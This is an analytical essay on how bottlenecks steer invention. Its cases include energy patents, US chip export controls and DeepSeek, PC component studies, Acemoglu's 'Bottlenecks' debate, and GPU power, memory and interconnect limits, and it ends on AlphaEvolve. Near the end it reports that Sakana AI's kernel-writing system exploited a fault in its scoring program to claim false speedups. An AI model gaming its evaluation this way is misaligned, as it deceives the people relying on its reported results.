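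In most of the technologies, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, whereas energy prices did not peak until 1981, so inventive effort can decline while a shortage persists. Popp attributes the decline to inventors having used up the easier ideas. To test this, Popp used citations between patents to measure how useful earlier inventions were to later inventors, and found that this usefulness declined over time. Both high prices and useful earlier knowledge increased patenting, and leaving earlier knowledge out of the analysis made the effect of prices look smaller than it was.

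Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, measured the efficiency of new products rather than patents, which do not show how much energy anyone saved. They associate a quarter to a half of the improvement in efficiency over two decades with rising energy prices. The response to prices grew considerably after the government required efficiency labels, perhaps because buyers could now see what they would save. A sizeable part of the improvement was unrelated to prices or regulations.

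*The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001) estimates that two thirds of the change in energy use in response to prices came from simple substitution, as firms used less energy and more of other inputs, and one third came from new inventions. This is one of the few direct estimates of how much relief from scarcity invention provides.

### American limits on chip exports to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but this is a weaker natural experiment than the others. The US government acted partly because Chinese AI was progressing, so the shock was not independent of the research it affected. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and some later rented or smuggled more. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rules, and AI companies everywhere were soon short of chips.

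The rules do allow a sharper test, because they restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. The American chipmaker Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It computed about as fast as the H100 for AI work, but its links to neighbouring chips carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The rules had created a technological imbalance, in Rosenberg's sense, that anyone could measure from the specifications.

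The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Its 2025 paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the engineers avoided tensor parallelism, a common method of splitting each calculation between chips, because the slower links made it inefficient. According to the model's December 2024 technical report, they also scheduled computation and communication to overlap, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the communication. This is good evidence that the slower links directed their work, although it comes from one company and has no comparison group.

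It is less clear that the controls turned DeepSeek towards efficiency in general, since every AI company gains from cheaper training, whether or not it can buy the best chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, started building a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a 2024 paper by its engineers, reported that a cheaper version of the chip had allowed them to nearly match the performance of Nvidia's own system at half the cost. V3 also saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, but Google and others were already using this approach, called *mixture of experts*.

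Chinese models could also have improved because their developers were catching up, by hiring more researchers and learning from published methods. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 cost about as much as one would expect from the rate at which training costs were already falling. Amodei supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, but he is right to compare V3 with the existing trend. Showing that the controls redirected research would require evidence that Chinese researchers shifted towards efficiency after 2022 by more than researchers elsewhere did.

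Later papers show that DeepSeek was still working around its limited hardware. In January 2026 its researchers described Engram, a large lookup table that can sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarcer fast memory attached to AI chips. But efficiency had only reduced DeepSeek's disadvantage. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation.

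The controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The government had already set up a national chip fund in 2014, but the fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, makes up for weaker chips by connecting 384 of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. At that point Huawei's chips were a partial substitute for Nvidia's, and using them took more electricity and engineering time.

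### From a scarce input to a lagging component

The studies of cotton and farm labour are the best evidence so far that bottlenecks affect the direction of invention, because they compare inventors who had a reason to respond with others who had much less. But they mostly concern an input that became scarce, not a component that had fallen behind. Everyone learns of a blockade or a change in the law on the same day, whereas the weak frame of a lathe may trouble only a few engineers. The Indian cotton machines and the H800 come closest to Rosenberg's imbalances, and in both cases people worked on the weak part, but neither case shows how inventors respond to a lag that builds up slowly.

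The evidence that invention relieved the scarcity is weaker, because patents measure inventive effort better than success. Yarn per pound of cotton, energy use and farm output are better measures of relief. They suggest that invention provided part of the relief, while substitution, existing machines and new suppliers provided much of the rest.

None of these studies tests the speed claim, because the shortage and the research grew together. The order of the cotton patents is weak evidence that the speed of improvement depended partly on what engineers could already make when the shortage began. Carding machines, which British firms already knew how to build, improved within a year or so, while gins took two or three.

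## Statistical studies of firms, patents and industries

Unlike a blockade, a lag that builds up slowly has no starting date, so researchers have to measure it over time and check whether inventors respond. In the personal computer industry, they did. But a study of American industry found that suppliers' rates of progress became more uneven over several decades, and that this may have slowed productivity growth. The growing unevenness is puzzling if inventive effort moves to whatever lags.

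### Constraints inside the personal computer

Different firms make the processor, memory, disk drive and other parts of a personal computer, and the parts connect through standard interfaces. Each firm can improve its part at its own pace, so a fast processor may spend much of its time waiting for a slow disk.

Ethiraj (2007), in *Allocation of inventive effort in complex product systems*, used product reviews in technical journals to trace which components held the PC back between 1981 and 1998, and tried to predict how inventive effort would later shift. Because the reviews came before the effort, the study largely avoids identifying bottlenecks in hindsight. But reviewers may have complained most about parts that manufacturers had already promised to improve, in which case some of the research began before the complaints.

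Ethiraj tested three hypotheses:

1. When a component becomes a constraint, firms invest in research to remove it.
2. Makers of *slack* components, which have capacity to spare, have a strong incentive to work on constraints in other components.
3. This incentive grows with the amount a firm has already spent on research into its own slack component.

The results strongly supported all three. This is good evidence that bottlenecks direct invention, though it concerns lagging components rather than inputs that suddenly became scarce.

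A firm may gain more from improving another firm's component than its own. In the earlier example of complements, doubling the lagging input added 17.5 times as much output as doubling the leading one. If both improvements cost the same, the leading input's maker would need to collect only about 6% of the extra value from improving the lagging input to gain as much as it would from improving its own. Intel, which made processors, seems to have reasoned this way. In 1992 it introduced PCI, a faster connection between the processor and parts such as graphics cards, and let other firms use the design.

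Past research spending is harder to explain as an incentive, because a firm cannot get the money back whatever it does next. But a firm that has spent heavily on its component may have more performance that customers cannot yet use, and more engineers able to work on the problem.

Ethiraj describes the effect of modular design as paradoxical. Standard connections between components speed up technical change, but they limit what a firm earns from improving its own component when the other components improve more slowly. This gives firms a reason to extend their research beyond the components they sell.

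Components also depend on each other unequally. For example, the designer of a graphics card has to follow the standard for the connection, while whoever sets that standard has more freedom. Ethiraj and Posen (2013), in *Do product architectures affect innovation productivity in complex product ecosystems?*, used patents to measure such dependencies in the PC and how they changed. They argued that designers who must take in more information from other components have fewer profitable projects to choose from, while the designers of those other components have more. They also argued that firms with disproportionate influence on the rest of the system can steer its progress and produce more innovations themselves. The patent data strongly supported these predictions.

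A component can therefore lag because its makers have to wait for decisions made elsewhere. In the design-complexity model, by contrast, a part improves slowly because changing it disturbs other parts. If makers are waiting on such decisions, the firm best placed to remove the constraint may sometimes be the one that sets the standard, even if it doesn't make the lagging part.

Ethiraj's hypotheses leave the relief claim open, because the measured gaps between components could have persisted however hard firms worked on them.

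### Uneven progress among an industry's suppliers

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) looked for the effects of imbalance across the American economy. They measured progress by *total factor productivity* (TFP), which rises when an industry's output grows by more than its use of labour, capital, energy and materials can explain. Their data cover 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, and another 42 industries from 1987.

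They start from the idea that an industry innovates more easily when its inputs improve together. Better sensors and engine software, for example, will not give a car maker a good electric car if batteries have stood still. For each industry and each five-year period, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers and the variance of that growth, which measures how widely the suppliers' growth rates differ. Suppliers on which the industry spends more count for more in both figures. The basic estimate for manufacturing is

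own growth = 0.81 × (average supplier growth) − 0.74 × (variance of supplier growth) + an adjustment for the period

Suppose an industry divides its spending equally between two suppliers. If both grow by 10%, the variance is zero. If one grows by 20% and the other not at all, the average is still 10%, but the variance is 0.01, and the industry's predicted growth is 0.74 percentage points lower. This reduction rises with the square of the gap, so a gap twice as large would lower predicted growth by about 3 points.

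The table shows how the coefficient on the variance changes in some of the study's other tests. A more negative coefficient means a larger penalty for uneven progress. An estimate smaller in magnitude than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The productivity and patent coefficients are in different units, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Test | Coefficient on variance | Standard error |
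|---|---|---|
| Productivity, manufacturing | −0.74 | 0.12 |
| Same, allowing for each industry's own trend | −0.91 | 0.12 |
| Same as first row, without computers and electronics | −1.23 | 0.59 |
| Productivity, all industries, using European data to predict suppliers' growth | −0.90 | 0.39 |
| Productivity, nine countries | −0.82 | 0.21 |
| Patents, all fields | −0.96 | 0.27 |
| Patents, without the broad category that includes computers | −0.10 | 0.26 |
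| Patents, American firms only | −0.32 | 0.22 |

The same events might have affected both American industries and their suppliers. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted the growth of American suppliers from the growth of the same industries in France, Germany and Britain, and the estimate hardly changed. They also found that slow growth was not associated with uneven progress among suppliers over the next five years, as it might have been if both reflected a longer trend.

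The patent analysis used citations to identify which fields each field draws on. A field tended to patent less when patenting in its source fields grew unevenly. An increase of one standard deviation in the variance of growth across source fields was associated with a drop in the field's own patent growth equal to nearly half its average. But the effect almost disappears when the category that includes computing is left out. Most of the estimates for individual firms are also negative, but one that compares each firm only with itself is positive.

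The productivity result holds when computers and electronics are excluded, but the estimate becomes much less precise. When Acemoglu and colleagues also allow for each industry's own trend, it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

### Would manufacturing productivity have grown twice as fast?

In this dataset, the variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s. Productivity grew faster in computers and semiconductors while it stagnated in other industries. The rise in variance is noticeably smaller without the computer and electronics sector.

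Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level, TFP growth in manufacturing would have averaged 6.5% in 1997–2007, close to its pace in the previous two decades, instead of 3.3%. *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* (Chicago Booth Review, 2023) does not make clear that the calculation holds the variance at its earlier level, not growth itself.

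They also tried a smaller change, in which growth falls by a fifth in the ten fastest-growing industries and rises in the slower half just enough to keep the average the same. Manufacturing TFP growth would then have been 0.6 percentage points higher. In the conference draft, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) put this gain at 1.1 points. The draft weighted industries by real value added and the published version by sales, which may explain the difference. Acemoglu and colleagues call their magnitudes suggestive but "far from definitive".

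A further reason for caution is that the estimated equation departs from the theory behind it, in which progress by any supplier always helps its customers. In the equation, if no other supplier progresses, growth of up to about 54% in five years by a small supplier helps its customers, and any growth beyond that harms them. The variance only approximates the theory, and the approximation is worst for extreme growth rates. Computers, which had such growth rates, account for much of the increase in variance on which the counterfactual depends.

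A supplier can also improve slowly without holding anyone back. The study lists pharmaceutical preparations, basic chemicals and turbine generators among the main bottlenecks of 1997–2007, because faster growth in these industries would have done most to reduce the variance. But a chemical that has cost the same for 20 years may be perfectly adequate for the firms that buy it. Ethiraj's reviewers judged that a particular part was limiting the computer, but productivity statistics don't include that kind of judgement.

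### The objections to the data

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, object first to the timing. American TFP growth slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. Acemoglu and colleagues do not explain these changes in their paper, and their main dataset looks very different from others. Their counterfactual is meant to explain slow growth in 1997–2007, but most of that decade falls between the speedup and the later slowdown.

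Fernald and Piga also found anomalies in the dataset's factor shares, the cost shares used to weight each input when calculating TFP. Correcting them made the apparent harm from uneven progress larger, if anything. But when Fernald and Piga repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers seemed, if anything, to be good for growth. They concluded that the harm from imbalance was an interesting but unproven conjecture.

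In the published paper, Acemoglu and colleagues adopted the correction to the factor shares, for which they thank Fernald, and found similar patterns. They also report that their American results hold when they combine the industries into 30 broad groups. Their estimate for nine countries, from a different dataset that also has 30 industries, is negative too. Broad categories alone therefore probably don't explain the reversal, and data quality may be the main cause of the disagreement.

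The timing problem remains, because the counterfactual still treats 1997–2007 as a single slow period. Measured TFP growth in computers also depends on how statisticians adjust prices for better quality. If they record most of the improvement in computers but miss some of it in valves or chemicals, progress will look more uneven than it was. Imbalance between industries plausibly does harm, but the evidence for this is weaker than Ethiraj's evidence that research moves towards a constraint within one product.

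### Why research might reach a component but not an industry

Acemoglu and colleagues did not test whether research moved towards lagging suppliers, so widening imbalances do not directly contradict Ethiraj. Research could have moved towards those suppliers and failed, or gone elsewhere. Their patent figures suggest that much of it went elsewhere. American patents rose from 99,000 in 1990 to 208,000 in 2010, and electronics and information technology accounted for about 80% of the increase. Inventors were concentrating on fields already ahead, perhaps because these had large markets or were easier to improve. Some of these patents may have helped lagging industries, since the information category includes instruments, but the overall pattern does not fit the claim that bottlenecks direct invention. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether markets tend to clear bottlenecks or make them worse.

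Constraints are easier to see in a PC than in a product such as an industrial valve. The PC's parts sit in one box, a reviewer can swap one and rerun the same test, and thousands of potential customers read the result. A valve manufacturer may know that a particular alloy limits its designs, but the alloy's maker may sell to hundreds of industries and never hear about the problem.

A firm that could remove a constraint also needs to gain from doing so. Intel could expect to sell more processors if the rest of the PC improved. But in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a supplier's progress makes it easier for its customers to innovate, and the supplier earns nothing extra from their innovations, so it does less research than would be best for the economy. Its customers also do less research while their inputs are unbalanced, because each pound they spend is less likely to produce an innovation.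 An imbalance can therefore reduce research by the firms it holds back without increasing research on the lagging part.

Even within one product, patents can draw research away from the bottleneck. Choi and Gerlach (2011) modelled firms whose inventions are useful only in combination. A firm that patents one component can demand payment from a rival that succeeds with another, so firms rush to claim the easier component and too few work on the harder one. The result is theoretical, but it shows that research on complementary parts is not always proportional to need. If a single firm controls the bottleneck, others may be unable to work on it. Pai-Ling Yin and a co-author argue that firms shut out of a market this way can move their research to new markets that the existing technology serves badly, and that this can eventually overcome the bottleneck. These firms get around the constraint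 by building something else, much as the developers of alternating current got around the limits of direct current.

*The Distribution of R&D Effort in Systemic Industries* (Ethiraj and Puranam, 2004) found that PC component makers got more from research on their own component if they also did research on the rest of the system, although this benefit diminished as the wider research grew. Part of the benefit of working on somebody else's constraint can therefore come from what a firm learns about its own product. This is more likely in a PC, where many of the parts draw on the same electronics, than between industries that have little science in common. A maker of surgical instruments held back by a plastic or a steel usually has to wait for someone else's research, as farmers with exhausted soil had to wait for chemists.

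## Performance records of computing hardware: power, memory and interconnect

Computer makers have published clock speeds, memory sizes and transfer rates for decades, so researchers can follow a lag between two components year by year. *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap* (Dedehayir and Mäkinen, 2008) proposes measuring this lag as a *performance gap*, which is the performance that the leading component makes available minus the performance that the lagging component uses.

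They applied it to PC games from 1996 to 2006, comparing the speed of processors with the minimum speed that games required. The games' requirements always lagged behind processor speeds. The gap grew until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300 megahertz, and then shrank. The gap between the memory on graphics cards and the graphics memory that games required widened throughout the period.

The gap between two components can widen even when both improve at the same percentage rate. In *Empirical study of the evolving PC technology system* (2008), Dedehayir and Mäkinen also measured the lag in time, and found that games stayed about three years behind graphics cards. Suppose that graphics memory doubles every year. When cards have 64 megabytes, games need 8, and the gap is 56. Three years later, cards have 512 megabytes and games need 64, so the gap is 448, but the ratio is still eight to one. Ratios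 and growth rates are therefore a better guide to whether a lag is getting worse.

A gap can also shrink because the leading component stops improving. Processor speeds nearly stopped rising around 2004, which probably helped games catch up. The gap may not have been a problem, since Dedehayir and Mäkinen suggest that developers held back demanding games until enough customers owned the hardware to run them.

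### Power and the end of rising clock speeds

Processor speeds stalled because of heat. A chip contains many tiny switches, called transistors, and each uses a little energy when it changes state. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, k. The energy per switch falls by k³, while k² as many transistors fit into the same area and each can switch k times as fast. The power used per unit of area therefore changes by

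k² × k × 1/k³ = 1

which means that it stays the same. With k at its usual value of about 1.4, each generation of chips could have twice as many transistors running 40% faster, without producing more heat.

The industry had already overcome one power limit. In the early 1980s most chips used nMOS circuits, which drew current even when they were not switching. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that manufacturers moved to CMOS circuits, which cut a processor's power to about a tenth. CMOS dated from 1963, so the remedy existed long before the lag, as the rotary converter did in electric power.

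Designers then used up the saving by roughly doubling clock speeds in each generation, instead of raising them by 40%, and power density rose 30-fold. By the early 2000s, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), processors drew close to 130 watts, the most that air cooling could handle.

At about the same time, engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor should block current below a certain *threshold voltage*, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through anyway. Each reduction of 100 millivolts in the threshold increases this leakage about tenfold, so going from 800 to 400 millivolts increases it 10,000-fold. Dennard had noted the problem in 1974, but for decades the leakage was too small to matter. Once the voltage stops falling, the energy per switch falls only by k, and the power per unit of area changes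 by

k² × k × 1/k = k²

or about 2. If designers had kept raising clock speeds, each generation would have produced twice as much heat from the same area.

Chipmakers worked around the power limit by putting several simpler processors, or *cores*, on one chip. The National Research Council compares Intel's Pentium 4 with its much older i486. If both used the same manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast but use 23 times as much power. Six i486 cores could therefore do the same work for about a quarter of the power, provided that programmers could divide the work among them. Some researchers had recommended this approach since the mid-1990s, but it attracted little attention until single processors stopped improving so quickly. This supports the claim that bottlenecks direct invention, since the power limit drew the industry to an idea it had largely ignored.

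Specialised chips were another way around the limit. Graphics processing units (GPUs) perform thousands of simple calculations at once and have become the standard chips for AI. In 2017 Nvidia added *tensor cores*, units that do little except multiply small grids of numbers, the operation that makes up most of the computation in an AI model. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers grew by 68.7% a year from 2007 to 2025. Performance per watt grew by 55.4% a year and power use by 8.6%, so most of the gain in speed came from better energy efficiency.

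Manufacturers also raised the limit. Nvidia's best chip used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025, well beyond the old limit for air cooling, and data centres now cool many such chips with liquid. The blog Rough Type had pointed out that cooling, long a solved problem in computing, had again become a reverse salient. But clock speeds did not resume their old rate of growth. The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and run at about 6 today.

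### Memory behind arithmetic

A processor can also sit idle because its data has not arrived. *Latency* is the delay before the first piece of data arrives, and *bandwidth* is the amount that can arrive each second. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee warned that processors were improving so much faster than memory that computers would hit a "memory wall". Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, retell their argument using the example of a processor that finds 80% of its data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory on the chip, and fetches the rest from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, memory alone determines the speed.

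A fetch from main memory now takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, or 300 cycles at 3 gigahertz. If the cache held the needed data 80% of the time, the average delay would be 60 cycles. Designers avoided most of this delay with larger caches, since a 99% hit rate reduces the average to 3 cycles. Processors can also work on other instructions while they wait. Both methods work around the latency of main memory, which has improved very little.

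Caches help much less with large AI models, whose billions of parameters do not fit in them. The chip has to keep reading the parameters from main memory, so bandwidth matters more than latency. The table compares three records of annual growth, including one from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

| Record | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues: server hardware over 20 years | 73% | 26% |
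| Epoch AI: 47 AI chips, up to 2023 | 35% | 19% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: Nvidia's best chips, 2007–2025 | 69% | 30% |

In all three records, arithmetic speed grew much faster than memory bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues calculate that over 20 years arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold. Epoch AI, a research group, reports slower growth in arithmetic because its figure leaves out a further tenfold gain from switching to 16-bit tensor cores.

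Chip designers partly chose this imbalance. Gholami and colleagues say that designers of AI chips often gave up caches to fit more arithmetic units, and paid relatively little attention to work that memory limits. The record for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use more than AI companies do, shows that designers had a choice, because Nvidia gave it lower priority and its speed grew only 7.3% a year faster than memory bandwidth. This fits poorly with the claim that bottlenecks direct invention, since much of the effort went into the part that was already ahead. But extra arithmetic was probably cheaper to add, which can make it sensible to keep improving the leading part.

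### Testing which part is the limit

The time a calculation takes is roughly the larger of two numbers:

operations ÷ arithmetic speed, and bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program must therefore perform about 300 operations for each byte it reads.

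Suppose the chip runs a model with 30 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. To produce one *token* (a word or part of a word) for one user, it has to read all 60 billion bytes, which takes 18 milliseconds. It also performs about two operations for each parameter, or 60 billion, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth is the limit, so doubling it would double the speed at which the chip produces tokens, while doubling the arithmetic speed would make no difference.

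If the chip serves 100 users together, it reads the parameters once and uses them 100 times. Arithmetic now takes 6 milliseconds, still less than the 18 needed for reading, so the chip produces 100 tokens in the time it needed for one. The two times become equal at about 300 users, and beyond that arithmetic is the limit.

Real systems reach this point less easily because they must store separate data, called a *key-value cache*, for each user's conversation. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this cache can take up nearly as much memory as the model itself. NVIDIA (2026) notes that AI agents make the problem worse because they carry growing conversation histories from one step to the next.

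Gholami and colleagues found the same effect when they ran small language models on an ordinary processor. GPT-2, which produces text one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole passage at once, although the two models are about the same size and need similar amounts of arithmetic.

### Has the memory gap stopped widening?

Nvidia's published specifications are more recent than the long-run averages. The last column shows how many 16-bit operations each chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte.

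| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (TB/s) | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 29 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 139 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 295 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8 | 1.8 | 281 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 22 | 3.6 | 182 |

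The memory gap widened tenfold between 2016 and 2022. The switch to tensor cores in 2017 multiplied it by almost five, and later chips roughly doubled it again. Since 2022 the gap has narrowed by more than a third. A Rubin chip would read the 60-billion-byte model in 2.7 milliseconds instead of 18.

The venture capital firm Wing reaches the opposite conclusion in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. It argues that the gap widens in every generation, with low-precision arithmetic becoming at least 56 times faster from the A100 to Rubin while bandwidth grew only 11-fold. But the figure of 56 appears to come from comparing the A100's speed on 16-bit numbers with Rubin's on 8-bit numbers, which are easier to process. With 16-bit numbers on both, Rubin is about 13 times faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Nvidia's preferred measure of progress for mixing number formats in the same way.

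Wing's conclusion is partly right for numbers stored in fewer bits, which designers now concentrate on. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 can perform about 590 operations for each byte it reads, and Rubin about 800. Whether the gap has narrowed therefore depends on which number format a model uses.

Stacked memory did the most to raise bandwidth directly rather than work around the lack of it. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. Nvidia adopted it in 2016. The latest version, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits. For years, however, arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth.

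### Moving less data

Other methods use memory less instead of making it faster. One is to store fewer intermediate results and recalculate the others when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory needed for training by a factor of up to five, but requires 20% more arithmetic.

*FlashAttention*, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a similar idea to *attention*, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. The usual method writes a large table of comparisons to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks small enough to stay on the chip and keeps running totals, so it never has to store the whole table. In one test on an A100, it did 13% more arithmetic than the usual method but moved 4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

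This success exposed another limit, the speed of calculating exponentials. Attention requires many of them, and a separate part of the chip calculates them. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, tensor cores became about twice as fast but the exponential units did not. A later version, FlashAttention-4, therefore calculates some exponentials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units.

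Storing numbers in fewer bits also reduces the data to be moved. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data but usually doubles the speed of arithmetic too, so the imbalance between data movement and arithmetic stays about the same. The method also has a limit, because a number cannot take up less than one bit, and models usually lose accuracy well before that.

These workarounds show why the elasticity of substitution, σ, is hard to measure for hardware. For a fixed program, arithmetic and bandwidth are almost perfect complements, with σ close to 0, because extra arithmetic capacity doesn't help while the chip waits for data. But a programmer can rewrite the program to use plentiful arithmetic in place of scarce bandwidth, as Dao did. An estimate of σ that ignores such rewriting will overstate how rigid the bottleneck is.

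### Links between chips

Splitting a model across several chips also eases the memory limit. Eight H100s that each hold an eighth of the 30-billion-parameter model can read it in 2.3 milliseconds, compared with 18 for one chip. But the chips then have to exchange results, so the links between them can become the next bottleneck. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) predicts that the delay, bandwidth and coordination of these links will become the main constraints as models spread over more chips.

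If the chips exchange results 120 times for each token and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.2 milliseconds per token. Eight chips would then need 3.5 milliseconds per token, making them about five times as fast as one chip. With 64 chips, reading would take only 0.3 milliseconds, but the exchanges would still take 1.2, so the total would be 1.5 milliseconds, about 12 times as fast as one chip. In practice, exchanges among more chips usually take longer, so the gain would be smaller.

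Gholami and colleagues found that interconnect bandwidth grew only 30-fold in 20 years, even more slowly than memory bandwidth. More recently, between Nvidia's H100 and Rubin, the links between chips and 16-bit arithmetic both became about four times faster. Memory bandwidth grew more than sixfold over the same period, so the links have fallen further behind memory.

PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the main processor, used to be a severe bottleneck, but engineers have nearly removed the constraint by improving the connection itself. *Rethinking Analytical Processing in the GPU Era* (2025) reports that PCIe bandwidth has been doubling every two years and that the sixth generation reaches 128 gigabytes a second, about as fast as the main processor's own memory.

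Distance makes the links between AI chips harder to improve. At the highest data rates, a plain copper cable works over only a metre or two. Optical fibre carries signals much further, but converting them between electricity and light uses power. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that optical links would have needed 20 kilowatts in a 72-chip rack that used 120. The company used copper instead, and packed the chips closely together. Huawei's CloudMatrix, which spreads its chips over many racks, uses optical links, which add to its heavy electricity consumption.

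In 2026 optical links are normal between racks, but Nvidia's Rubin racks still use copper inside. Google has connected racks of its own AI chips through optical switches since about 2020. The main attempt to reduce the power that optical links use is *co-packaged optics*, which puts the converter beside the switch chip so that the electrical signal travels only a short distance. In 2025 Nvidia announced such switches for traffic between racks and said they would be 3.5 times as power-efficient as designs with separate converters.

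Software can also hide some of the delay, as DeepSeek's engineers did by overlapping communication with computation.

### Why total performance kept rising

Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore rose by only about 25% a year, and most of the growth came from building larger machines. Companies can keep doing this only while they can pay for the chips and find the electricity to run them.

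Companies also spent more on memory, the lagging part. Somala estimates in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. This does not prove that more research went into memory, and some of the increase may reflect higher prices during a shortage.

Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest that memory bandwidth has recently been catching up with computing capacity across the industry as well as in Nvidia's best chips.

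Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total speed on 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Arithmetic speed alone would therefore have understated the gain, as one would expect when the parts that had been holding a system back begin to improve faster than the rest.

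## AI applied to its own inputs: what has been observed

Memory and the links between chips are only some of the inputs to AI progress. Developers also need algorithms, training data, electricity, *research compute* (the computing power they use for experiments), and people to decide which ideas to test and which results to believe. AI systems now help improve most of these inputs, but they have helped much more with software than with anything that has to be physically built.

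### AlphaEvolve and AI-written kernels

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a system for improving computer programs that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May 2025. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores any new version. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve selects versions that score well, combines and alters them, and repeats the cycle.

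The table lists results that affect Google's own computing or the electricity supply, including later ones from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). A *kernel* is a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a chip.

| Target | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in data centres | frees 0.7% of Google's computing resources | previous scheduling |
| Kernel used in training Gemini | 23% faster, cutting training time by 1% | existing kernel |
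| Rules for what a cache should discard | better rules in two days | months of human work |
| Spanner, a large database | 20% less surplus data written to storage | previous settings |
| Model for planning power flows on a grid | finds a workable plan in over 88% of cases | 14% of cases |

The kernel result shows how speeding up one part of training can have little effect on the total time. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%.

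The 0.7% scheduling gain is also small compared with the capacity added by new chips. Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, new chips add 0.7% in roughly two days. Still, Google had good reason to look for a better scheduling rule, because it costs far less than new data centres.

People choose AlphaEvolve's targets. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces that would have the greatest impact if sped up. This supports the claim that bottlenecks direct invention, but only among parts that a program can score. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic test, so it cannot work on other parts, even those that lag far behind.

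Automatic scores can also mislead. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels and said it had achieved speedups of 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that the system had exploited a fault in the scoring program, and that one kernel scored as 150 times faster than the original was in fact slower. Google's kernel is more convincing evidence because Google used it in actual training and measured the time saved.

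### AI in chip design

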